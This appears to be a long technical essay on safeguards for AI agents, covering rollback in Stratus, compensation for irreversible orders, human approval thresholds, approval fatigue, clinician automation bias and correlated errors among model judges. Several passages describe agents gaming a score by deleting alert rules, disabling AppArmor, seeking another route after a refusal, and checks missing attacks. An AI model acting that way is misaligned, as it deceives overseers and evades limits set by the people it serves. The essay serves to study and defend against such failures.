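An agent with narrow permissions can still make a wrong change within them. If the harness can roll that change back quickly, the mistake may disrupt service for a few minutes instead of causing a long outage. Once an agent has sent an order to another company, no one can restore the earlier state, but the harness may be able to compensate, which means taking a second action that offsets the first, such as cancelling the order and paying a fee.

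### Commit or undo

Stratus, which had the highest repair rate in the SREGym tests, relies on rollback. As Chen, Pan and colleagues explain in *STRATUS* (2025), it divides the work among four agents. Two of them detect and diagnose failures and can't change anything. Another makes repairs, and the last one undoes them. Each repair attempt has four steps:

1. Record the state of the system and score how bad the failure is.
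2. Run a batch of up to 20 commands.
3. Score the system again.
4. Commit (keep the changes) if the score is the same or lower and the system hasn't crashed. Otherwise, undo the whole batch.

The score, called severity, is a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy servers

A service agreement is a promise to customers, for example about response times. The weights are positive and reflect how much each problem matters. A complete crash has infinite severity. If each alert has a weight of 1, each broken agreement 5 and each unhealthy server 2, then four alerts, one broken agreement and three unhealthy servers give a severity of 15.

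Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with several repairs, including these three:

| Repair | Severity before, during and after the batch | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty server | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commit | 9 |
| Upgrade a program | 15 → 22 → 11 | Commit | 11 |
| Upgrade a program with a faulty image | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 |

In the failed upgrade, the agent stops the running copies of a program, switches to the faulty image (a packaged copy of the program) and starts three new copies. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Because severity is now higher than before the upgrade, the undo agent restores the old image, and severity returns to 15. The original fault remains, but the agent can try a different repair.

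Stratus saves the state of each object before changing it, so it can undo its changes by restoring the objects in reverse order. This works well on Kubernetes because operators describe the state they want and the software brings the system into line with it. Stratus can undo a change by submitting the old description. It rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

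### The guarantee and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues prove that severity never ends a batch above its starting value. They make three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- No batch has more than 20 commands.

The proof is by induction. Let b be the severity when the agent first detects the failure, and suppose severity is at most b before some batch. If the agent commits the batch, severity is no higher than before. If it undoes the batch, severity returns to its old value. Reading doesn't change anything. Severity is still at most b in each case, so it is at most b after every batch.

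The limit of 20 commands plays no part in this argument. It only keeps each batch short.

The proof also needs the unlisted assumption that only the agents change the system. In a live data centre, a disk can fail or traffic can surge between two batches. If that raises severity from 15 to 40, the agent compares its next repair with 40 and could commit a change that leaves severity at 35.

Users can also suffer while a batch is running. Chen and colleagues call severity "visible" only between batches, when the other agents can see it, but a customer whose request fails at severity 30 notices immediately. If an agent makes five failed attempts of two minutes each, users get ten minutes of worse service, even though severity returns to 15 after each attempt.

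An operator could stop a batch as soon as severity passes a set limit, but repairs often make things worse temporarily, so a low limit would also stop good ones. A limit of 20, for example, would have stopped the successful upgrade in the table, which passed through 22 on its way to 11. A higher limit would let bad repairs run longer.

### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues tested Stratus with GPT-4o on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab. It solved nine, and the next-best agent solved six. When they removed undo but still let the agent retry, it solved only three, because each new attempt started from the damage left by the last. With no retries, it solved two.

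Stratus retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems and at least five times on more than 30%. These retries slowed it to an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 223 for the next-best agent. Over 100 similar incidents, Stratus would repair about 23 more than that agent but take almost ten minutes longer on each.

Stratus solved nine of 18 ITBench problems with or without undo. An agent can pass eight of those nine just by restarting programs, so Stratus rarely did damage that it needed to undo.

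Undo may matter less for newer models if they make fewer bad repairs than GPT-4o. The closest thing to a replication of Stratus's results is SREGym, by a team that includes several of Stratus's developers. With both agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Stratus had a repair rate of 78.5%, slightly above Claude Code's 75.6%. Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for Stratus's result. But when they added harmless disturbances, Stratus's rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's was 76.3%.

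These comparisons are between whole agents, so they don't isolate the effect of undo. One possible reason for Stratus's drop is that an unrelated disturbance can make a good repair look like a failure, and the agent then undoes it. An operator could reduce this problem by waiting a minute and scoring the system again before undoing anything, unless the first score shows a serious outage. However, waiting prolongs the damage from bad repairs.

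The evidence that undo helps comes mainly from 13 problems and an old model. There is still a case for including undo even if it doesn't raise the repair rate, because an agent that fails to fix a fault should at least leave the system as it found it.

### Harm that the severity score misses

The commit rule protects only what the score measures. If an agent deletes the rules that trigger the four alerts in the earlier example, severity falls from 15 to 11, and the agent commits a change that repairs nothing and leaves engineers with less warning of the next failure.

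A change that weakens security can pass in the same way. An agent that disables AppArmor to get a program running, as two configurations in InfraBench did, removes an alert without adding to the score. Data loss also goes unnoticed if no alert covers it. Even a score that covers the right things may be taken too early to show the harm, as with a slow memory leak or a repair that fails at the next restart.

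Adding security to the weighted sum wouldn't solve the problem, because a large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh a loss of security. An operator should set separate conditions for committing that apply whatever the score. The harness could require that alert rules and security settings are unchanged and that no database has lost records. Some good repairs would fail these conditions, and an engineer would have to handle them. If three of 100 incidents a month need a change to an alert rule or a security setting, and an engineer spends 20 minutes on each of the three, that takes an hour a month.

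Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when a change affects an application's own data or an outside system. If customers place 40 orders a minute and the harness restores a database to its state five minutes earlier, it erases 200 orders. The harness can avoid this by restoring only the settings that the agent changed. If the agent changed customers' data, someone has to separate its changes from the customers'.

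### Locking out other writers

If two agents change the same system at once, undoing one agent's work may destroy the other's. Stratus prevents this with a lock that lets only one agent make changes at a time. An agent running a batch of 20 commands at 15 seconds each would hold the lock for five minutes. If six faults occurred together and each needed such a batch, the last would wait 25 minutes for its first repair attempt.

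A shorter batch would reduce the wait. Chen and colleagues varied the total number of steps an agent could take on AIOpsLab problems. The success rate rose from zero at three steps to about 54% at ten and levelled off after 15. This suggests an operator could shorten batches somewhat without losing many repairs, although the experiment limited total steps rather than the steps in each batch.

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou et al., 2025) keeps a single lock but assigns it by urgency, expected duration and how closely the tasks are related. This helps the most urgent repair, but the others still wait. Separate locks for each service let unrelated repairs run at the same time, but they are less safe when services depend on each other, because repairing one service can change the severity of a fault in another.

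Stratus's lock applies only to its own agents, so if an engineer corrects a setting while an agent is changing it, the undo step may restore the faulty value. Before undoing a change, the harness should compare the current value with the one the agent last wrote, and stop if they differ. An engineer then has to resolve the conflict, but that is better than losing a correct repair during an outage.

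### When the confirmation never arrives

Before an agent can undo an action, it has to determine whether the action happened. For example, a supplier's system may accept an order just before the connection fails. The agent receives only an error, and if it resends the order, the company gets two deliveries.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer, with and without a lost confirmation. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of runs in which no confirmation was lost. When the confirmation was lost, it recovered correctly in only 21% of the runs it could otherwise complete, and it duplicated an action in 66% of all runs with a lost confirmation. GLM-5.2 had similar recovery results and duplicated actions in 51% of runs.

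Most of these duplicates can be prevented with an idempotency key, a label that the harness attaches to a request. If a server receives the same label twice, it carries out the request only once. In the original test, three of the 12 services supported such keys, and the two models together recovered in 33% of runs. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared.

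The keys depend on both the supplier's system and the buyer's, so a purchasing manager should ask about them before connecting an agent. The keys can also block a real order. Sah and colleagues derive the key from the task and the details of the request, so two deliberate orders for 360 units within one task would count as one. Including a line number from the purchasing plan in the key would avoid this.

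If a supplier doesn't support keys, the agent can check whether the first order exists before trying again. On four of the tasks, this raised recovery from 43% to 75%. When the fault struck halfway through a change, checking led to recovery in only 26% of runs, and retries and keys never worked. An agent may see that a change is half finished but have no permitted way to repair it.

### Cancelling an order in reverse

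Sah and colleagues sort actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones, but didn't test compensation. The usual method of compensation is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each step with another that offsets it. If a later step fails, the software runs the offsetting steps in reverse order.

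Suppose an agent is buying parts for 50 pumps from several suppliers. It orders motors for $20,000, then housings machined to fit those motors for $12,000, and then books a lorry. The controllers come last, and their supplier turns out to have none. Without controllers the company can't build the pumps, so the agent cancels everything:

| Step | What the agent cancels | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lorry | $150 |
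| 2 | The housings (10% of the price) | $1,200 |
| 3 | The motors (5% of the price) | $1,000 |
| | Total | $2,350 |

The reverse order matters because the later purchases depend on the earlier ones. If the agent cancelled the motors first and the housing supplier then refused to cancel, the company would own housings with no motors to put in them. Cancelling the housings first lets the agent find out about the refusal while it can still keep the motors. However, it makes sense to cancel the motors first if their supplier allows free cancellation for only another ten minutes and the housing supplier is slow to answer.

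The agent should also compare the fees with the cost of going ahead. If another supplier has suitable controllers for $1,500 more, buying them is $850 cheaper than cancelling, before counting the profit on the pumps.

A better sequence can avoid many of the fees. If controllers are unavailable in one purchase out of ten, ordering them last incurs an average of $235 in cancellation fees per purchase. If the agent orders them first and they are unavailable, it pays no fees because it has nothing else to cancel yet. In general, an agent should start with the item most likely to fall through and leave the one with the highest cancellation fee until last, as far as dependencies between the parts allow.

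The harness can calculate the fees before it sends the first order. According to *POLAR* (2026), which presents a system for checking agents' tool calls, Stratus and SagaLLM, an earlier compensation system, let people audit recovery steps only after those steps have run. A purchasing manager would rather know in advance that backing out could cost $2,350. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any rule allowing an action also specify how to compensate for it, so the agent already has permission to cancel when it needs to. The quoted fee may still go up if the supplier starts work.

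### How well agents compensate

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves compensation out of the language model and into ordinary software. The software logs every tool call and its result. If a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally works back through the log and cancels everything. Developers can specify which tool offsets which, such as cancelling a flight to offset booking one. If they haven't, the software uses a language model to identify the offsetting tool.

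In one of the hardest tests, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. An ordinary agent failed all three, even when given instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. The researchers attribute the stronger model's worse results to hallucination, but three runs are too few to draw firm conclusions.

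On two scheduling problems with unexpected machine breakdowns, RAC succeeded in all six runs, while SagaLLM and the ordinary agent with recovery instructions each succeeded in three. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM.

Compensation can also get out of control. When SagaLLM ran without its limits on one of the scheduling problems, it kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. At a $10 cancellation fee each, these would have cost $340,000. A harness therefore needs to cap cancellations and fees as well as purchases.

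If RAC finds no way to compensate for a tool's actions, it treats the tool by default as having no side effects. This is dangerous because an agent could send a confidential email, fail at the next step and report a complete rollback. Perera and colleagues chose this default because raising an error for every such tool would interfere with harmless ones, like a command that prints text.

A safer approach would be for the operator to label each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance, and for the harness to treat any unlabelled tool as irreversible. Labelling 60 tools at 20 minutes each would take 20 hours. Engineers would also have to label new tools before an agent could use them unattended.

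People may discover a mistake long after the agent has finished. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, recommends linking every external action to the records that justified it. If a warehouse then finds a pallet that nobody scanned, a buyer can look up every order that relied on the wrong count and cancel those that haven't shipped. Such tools are still rare, since only 27 of the 435 works in the survey describe any way to roll back.

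### Actions that nobody can take back

Some actions can't be undone, such as giving a patient a tablet or showing a medical record to a stranger. The operator has to catch mistakes in these actions before they take effect.

One way to make an agent's actions reversible is a delay window, in which the harness holds an action for a set time so that someone can stop it. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar design for agents, in which local changes can be undone, but messages and requests to outside systems stay in a queue until the harness releases them.

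Delaying an action so that it can be cancelled helps only if new information arrives during the delay. Suppose a purchasing agent places 100 orders a day, one of them is wrong, and cancelling it after the supplier accepts costs $200. If a 30-minute delay reveals half of the wrong orders, it saves an average of $100 a day. If the delay also makes two orders a day miss the supplier's deadline, and faster freight costs $40 for each, the net saving falls to $20. Delaying just the orders with high cancellation fees would probably save more.

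The balance is harder to strike in healthcare. The renewal service described earlier handles 2,000 renewals a day and makes ten mistakes, of which pharmacists catch 70%. Holding each renewal for 12 hours might allow time for hospital notes to arrive that reveal two of the ten. Mistakes reaching patients would then fall from 3 a day to 2.4. If 5% of patients have already run out of tablets, they would miss 50 days of treatment between them during the wait, or about 83 days per mistake prevented. That is almost twice the figure for a physician's signature, though the wait takes none of the physicians' time. Letting patients who have run out skip the wait would avoid most of the missed days, but those patients would lose the protection it provides.

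A dry run, in which the system works out what a command would do without saving the result, takes much less time. Stratus uses this feature of Kubernetes where it can. A dry run can reveal a misspelt name or a change to the wrong service within seconds. It wouldn't necessarily have caught the faulty image, because the command was valid and the trouble began only when the program started. To catch that, the harness would have to start one copy of the new program without sending it any customer requests.

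For a purchase, a dry run can calculate the total price, the stock level after delivery and the cancellation fee. For a prescription, it can compare the new entry with the last one and the patient's record, but it can't show how the patient will react to the drug.

When a dry run can't predict the harm, an operator can make the action smaller. If an agent wrongly renews a drug for 90 days and someone notices on day ten, a phone call may stop the patient from taking the other 80 days of tablets. With a 30-day supply, a patient who never answers the phone has at most 20 days of tablets left. But 30-day supplies require three times as many renewals, and each one could be delayed.

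The harm from a leak is also easier to limit with some kinds of data than with others. An engineer can replace a leaked password within minutes, but a hospital can't change a leaked diagnosis. It can only warn the patient and ask the recipient to delete the data. So the harness should limit how many patient records an agent can send in one task. Suppose a hospital sets the limit at 20 and ten tasks a day need more. If a member of staff spends five minutes handling each of those tasks, the limit adds 50 minutes of work a day, but a hijacked agent can leak only 20 records per task instead of the whole database.

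## Deciding which actions need human approval

The usual safeguard for an irreversible action is to have a person approve it first. Approval delays every action it applies to, including the great majority that the agent got right, and prevents harm only if the reviewer notices a mistake. An operator therefore has to choose which actions justify the delay.

### When approval is worth the wait

The choice depends on five quantities:

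- q, the chance that the action is wrong
- d, the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches
- L, the loss from a wrong action
- c, the cost of a minute's delay
- w, the wait in minutes

On average, approval prevents a loss of q × d × L per action and costs c × w, so it pays when

q × d × L > c × w

Suppose an agent proposes a repair during an outage that costs $1,000 a minute. The repair has a 1% chance of being wrong, reviewers catch 60% of wrong repairs, and approval takes 15 minutes. Review therefore costs $15,000 in delay and prevents a wrong repair in 0.6% of cases, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong repair would cost more than $2.5 million. Restarting one program rarely does that much damage, but deleting a customer database might.

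Delaying a purchase order might cost $2 a minute, and approval might take an hour. With the same q and d, approval is worthwhile if a wrong order would lose more than $20,000. That loss can be much smaller than the order's price. If the company can cancel for a 5% fee and notices the mistake in time, only orders above $400,000 justify the wait.

The cost of approval also includes the reviewer's time. Five minutes at $60 an hour adds $5, which raises the purchasing threshold only from $20,000 to about $20,800. But if the order can wait a week without harm, that $5 is the only cost, and approval is worthwhile for any possible loss above about $830.

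*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar rule for an agent that can estimate its own chance of being right. The agent should pass a decision to a person when that chance is below 1 − (labour cost of a review ÷ cost of an error). If a review costs $5 and an error costs $500, the threshold is 99%. This is the same inequality as before, assuming that review causes no delay and the reviewer catches every error.

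*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for mistakes by whoever takes over, here a stronger model. If the stronger model is right 98% of the time and the costs are the same, the confidence threshold at the end of the task falls to 97%, so an agent that is 98% sure should finish the job itself. Both rules work only if an agent's confidence is lower when it is about to fail, which isn't true of many agents.

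Money is a poor measure of harm in medicine because it requires putting a price on injuries such as strokes. A hospital can instead compare the chances of harm directly. Suppose an agent prepares an antibiotic order for a patient with a suspected bloodstream infection. If 1% of orders are wrong, a clinician catches 60% of those, and a wrong order has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, approval prevents serious harm in 3 out of 10,000 patients. If waiting 15 minutes for approval raises every patient's risk of serious harm by 0.1 percentage points, the delay causes serious harm in 10 out of 10,000. Approval is then worthwhile only if a clinician can respond much faster. This comparison treats the two harms as equal, although they fall on different patients and a hospital may be liable for one and not the other.

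### How the wait grows with the workload

The wait depends on how busy the reviewer is. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer handles requests in order, requests arrive at random, and some reviews take much longer than others. The average wait in minutes, including the review, is then

w = 60 / (requests the reviewer can handle per hour − requests that arrive per hour)

If a reviewer can handle 20 requests an hour, at three minutes each, the average wait is 12 minutes when 15 requests arrive each hour and 60 minutes when 19 arrive. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five an hour, and 40 requests are waiting by the end of an eight-hour shift.

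Each extra approval request also delays the others. At 15 requests an hour, the total delay is 180 minutes for each hour of operation. At 16, it is 240 minutes, an average of 15 minutes per request. The sixteenth request therefore adds 60 minutes of delay, although it waits only 15 minutes itself. If delay costs $2 a minute, the request is worth adding only if a wrong action would lose more than $20,000. Counting only the request's own wait would put that threshold at $5,000.

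At 19 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer cuts the average wait from 60 minutes to about four. Each reviewer is then busy less than half the time, which can look wasteful to a manager who doesn't see how long requests would otherwise wait. Spare capacity is most valuable in a large outage, when many repair requests arrive together and delays do the most harm.

Operators can also send reviewers fewer requests. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York whose software drafted a reply to every patient message. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and 80% of the messages never received a reply, which meant that many drafts only gave staff more to read. For coding agents, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can act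 without asking for approval, but someone has to configure each new capability.

An agent can also do useful work while it waits for approval. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks one piece of information and can either search for it or ask a busy person. After asking, the agent should keep searching as long as the likely benefit of another search outweighs the resources it uses. In one worked example, it stops after five failed searches. A repair agent could similarly continue read-only checks and withdraw its request if it finds evidence against its diagnosis.

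### How often people catch a wrong action

The 60% catch rate in these examples may be far too high. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. That figure alone is weak evidence that users miss harmful commands, because most of the commands were probably safe.

The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

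The two lower catch rates raise the thresholds considerably:

| Share of wrong actions caught | Loss that justifies a 15-minute wait at $1,000 a minute | Loss that justifies a 60-minute wait at $2 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2.5 million | $20,000 |
| 13.6% | $11 million | $88,000 |
| 5% | $30 million | $240,000 |

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than engineers whose live systems were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it would replace most prompts with an automated check.

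Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher rate. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

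These participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, so they had little time to get tired. They may also have welcomed some of the extra actions. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it read their bank transactions.

Accounts of real mishaps are closer to Anthropic's result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do, as when a user approves a script without seeing its contents. The categories overlap, and the reports can't show how often review worked, because people rarely report accidents that were prevented.

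*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since users may approve actions out of fatigue or pressure to deliver. It suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo the action. Refusing an action may not prevent it, because agents tend to look for another way to do what the user has just refused. The harness therefore has to block the outcome as well as the particular command.

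Reviewers may do worse against an attacker, because a hijacked agent can surround a false remedy with true details.

An operator can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by adding known mistakes to the approval queue and making sure the harness never carries them out. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. At three minutes per request, the test takes five hours of review time. It may also keep reviewers more alert, since they know some requests are wrong.

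### Automation bias among clinicians

Clinicians have more training and more at stake than paid software testers, but they also accept wrong advice from AI. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a registered randomised trial of automation bias among 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

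*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning when the model's advice was flawed in three of six cases, compared with 84.9% when the advice had no errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the flawed advice only affected the three cases where it appeared, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

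Experience helps human reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough to make their review reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%.

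Reviewers can also reject good advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject recommendations on 21 fictional cases. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. They rejected 16.5% of the correct recommendations, but this figure may be too high because the researchers counted missing answers as rejections.

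If reviewers behaved this way with an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, then out of every 1,000 actions they would reject five of the 10 wrong ones and 163 of the 990 good ones. Reviewers in practice would probably reject far fewer of both, because more than half of the recommendations in the study were wrong and participants learned the right answer after each case. But an operator should still count wrongly rejected actions as a drawback of requiring approval.

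A person who agrees with an AI's wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake without it, so agreement alone doesn't show automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) covers 260 consultations that 13 Spanish physicians held with simulated patients, with or without an AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong, physicians gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't, presumably because the case misled them in the same way. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

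With the assistant, the share of consultations in which the physician included the right diagnosis in a list of up to three rose from 62.3% to 74.6%, but consultations took 10.7% longer. The study lists the assistant's maker among its affiliations.

Human review works better in some other settings. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (false statements) in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model caught most of these, and together they and the model made fewer errors overall. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition.

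A person checking a note can often compare it with a recording or with their own memory of the consultation, which may explain the good result. Reviewers who see only the agent's account of a case have nothing to compare it with. Even with notes, omissions are harder to spot than false statements. Checking a note took an average of 4.5 minutes in one simulation, which would limit a reviewer to about 13 an hour.

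### Alternatives to approving every action

Operators can approve a whole plan once instead of approving each step. If a repair needs 12 changes and each approval takes 12 minutes, approving them one by one takes almost two and a half hours, while approving the plan takes 12 minutes. People also seem to read plans more carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, although many of the rejected plans may have been rejected for style rather than safety.

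A plan can also reveal harm that no single step shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an action may require information from outside that action. For example, exporting a list of patients and emailing a file to a contractor may each be routine, but together they can leak the list.

However, a reviewer can't judge steps that the agent hasn't planned yet, and a repair often changes as new evidence comes in. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes a design in which the reviewer sees a summary of the plan, which may leave out a dangerous detail. The harness should therefore show the exact changes, run only those, and request approval again if the agent departs from them. If three repairs in ten need a second approval, the average wait rises from 12 minutes to about 16.

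Sampling takes the least staff time but prevents few individual mistakes. In the earlier example, the agent makes ten mistakes a day across 2,000 renewals. If physicians check a random 5% of the renewals before they go out and catch 60% of the mistakes in that sample, they stop about one mistake every three days.

Sampling is better at revealing a sudden rise in errors. If a software update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 5%, the same sample has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one mistake on the first day. The service will have issued nearly 100 wrong renewals by the end of that day, or nearly 3,000 by the end of the month if physicians wait until then to read the sample.

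Many systems require human approval only for actions above a risk threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends escalating when the agent's confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a set budget. This focuses human review on the actions where it is most useful.

Hospitals have used a similar approach for prescriptions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital whose software sorted alerts into three levels. Staff intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions behind mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those behind warnings and 1% of those behind reminders. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so attention alone doesn't explain the contrast. But the hospital issued 52,146 reminders, about 100 for each of the 517 prescriptions stopped. *Identifying false-positive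 drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that clinicians can override more than 90% of medication alerts.

If only orders above a set value need approval, some mistakes in smaller orders will go through. Suppose a company places 2,000 non-returnable orders a month below that threshold, at $3,000 each. If 1% are wrong, it loses $60,000 a month. Requiring approval for every order would save $36,000 of that if reviewers caught 60% of the errors, but delaying each order by an hour, at $2 a minute, would cost $240,000. The company is better off accepting the loss, as long as a limit on the daily total stops the agent from splitting one large order into several below the threshold.

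Asking users to set the thresholds may not help. In Yan's experiment, one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreach that got through. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

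The remaining option is to have a second model review actions. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check had allowed. The check's performance didn't decline in long sessions.

A model also answers quickly. If it takes six seconds and catches 89% of wrong actions, the threshold for a repair at $1,000 a minute falls from $2.5 million to about $11,000. If it also blocks 2% of good repairs, and each then waits 15 minutes for a person, the threshold rises to about $45,000. Anthropic doesn't say how often its check blocked safe commands in the experiment.

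The automated check still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. It also missed 12% of the synthetic attacks created by the safety company Apollo Research, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. A reviewing model may make the same errors as the agent, and it has no access to unrecorded facts, such as a side effect that a patient reported by phone.

A second model can also support a human reviewer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were deliberately wrong. Some physicians also saw the model's benchmark score and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

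Warnings don't help if people dismiss them. For another group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven that went beyond the task, and participants approved 46% of them.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its experiment gives reason to doubt that such review works when the change is one approval prompt among hundreds. An engineer who sees two such requests a week, each with the exact change and a way to check it independently, will probably catch more bad changes.

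## Running many agents at once

Operators add agents to get more work done, and some add a second agent to check the first. Adding agents does not make a site proportionally safer, because agents often fail for the same reason at the same time.

### Failures with a shared cause

Two agents can fail together for one reason, just as the network block and the credential could in the earlier example. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose an agent and the agent reviewing its work each fail with probability p, and a fraction β of each one's failures, called the beta factor, has a cause that also makes the other fail, such as a wrong stock count that both of them read. Then

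P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 1% and β is 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is about 0.008%. Both agents therefore fail together about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

Adding a third agent with the same weakness lowers the figure only to 0.10%, while halving the shared fraction to 5% lowers it to 0.06%. An operator therefore gains more by giving the reviewer its own source of information, such as a sensor that weighs the stock, than by adding another reviewer.

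Shared causes also matter when agents do separate jobs. Suppose 20 warehouses each have a purchasing agent that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, at least one agent fails on 18% of days, but two or more fail on the same day less than 2% of the time. If 10% of each agent's failures come from a cause that affects all 20, such as a faulty model update, they all fail together on about one day in 1,000. The average number of failures is the same, but human buyers who could cover for one agent can't do the work of all 20 at once.

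### How often models make the same mistake

The 10% in these examples may be far too low for two language models. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested automated checks on 560 agent actions that the checks should have blocked. Two of the checks were language-model judges, and each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. About half of the actions that one judge missed were therefore also missed by the other.

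Pairing a judge with a set of fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect if their misses were independent. However, no attacker was trying to evade the checks, and the rules missed more than half of the actions in a set from outside the areas they covered. Extra checks also raise more false alarms. If two checks each wrongly block 2% of 1,000 good actions a day, and rarely the same ones, people must review about 40 actions a day instead of 20.

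Buying models from different companies reduces shared mistakes only slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. After allowing for other factors, models from the same company agreed only about 2 and 7 percentage points more often, respectively, than models from different companies. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even across companies.

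A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent votes.

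Voting works better against mistakes that only one agent makes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 versions of a missile-defence program and ran each on a million random inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with the 115 inputs expected if the versions failed independently. Many versions used the same wrong geometric shortcut, even though different agents had written them in different programming languages.

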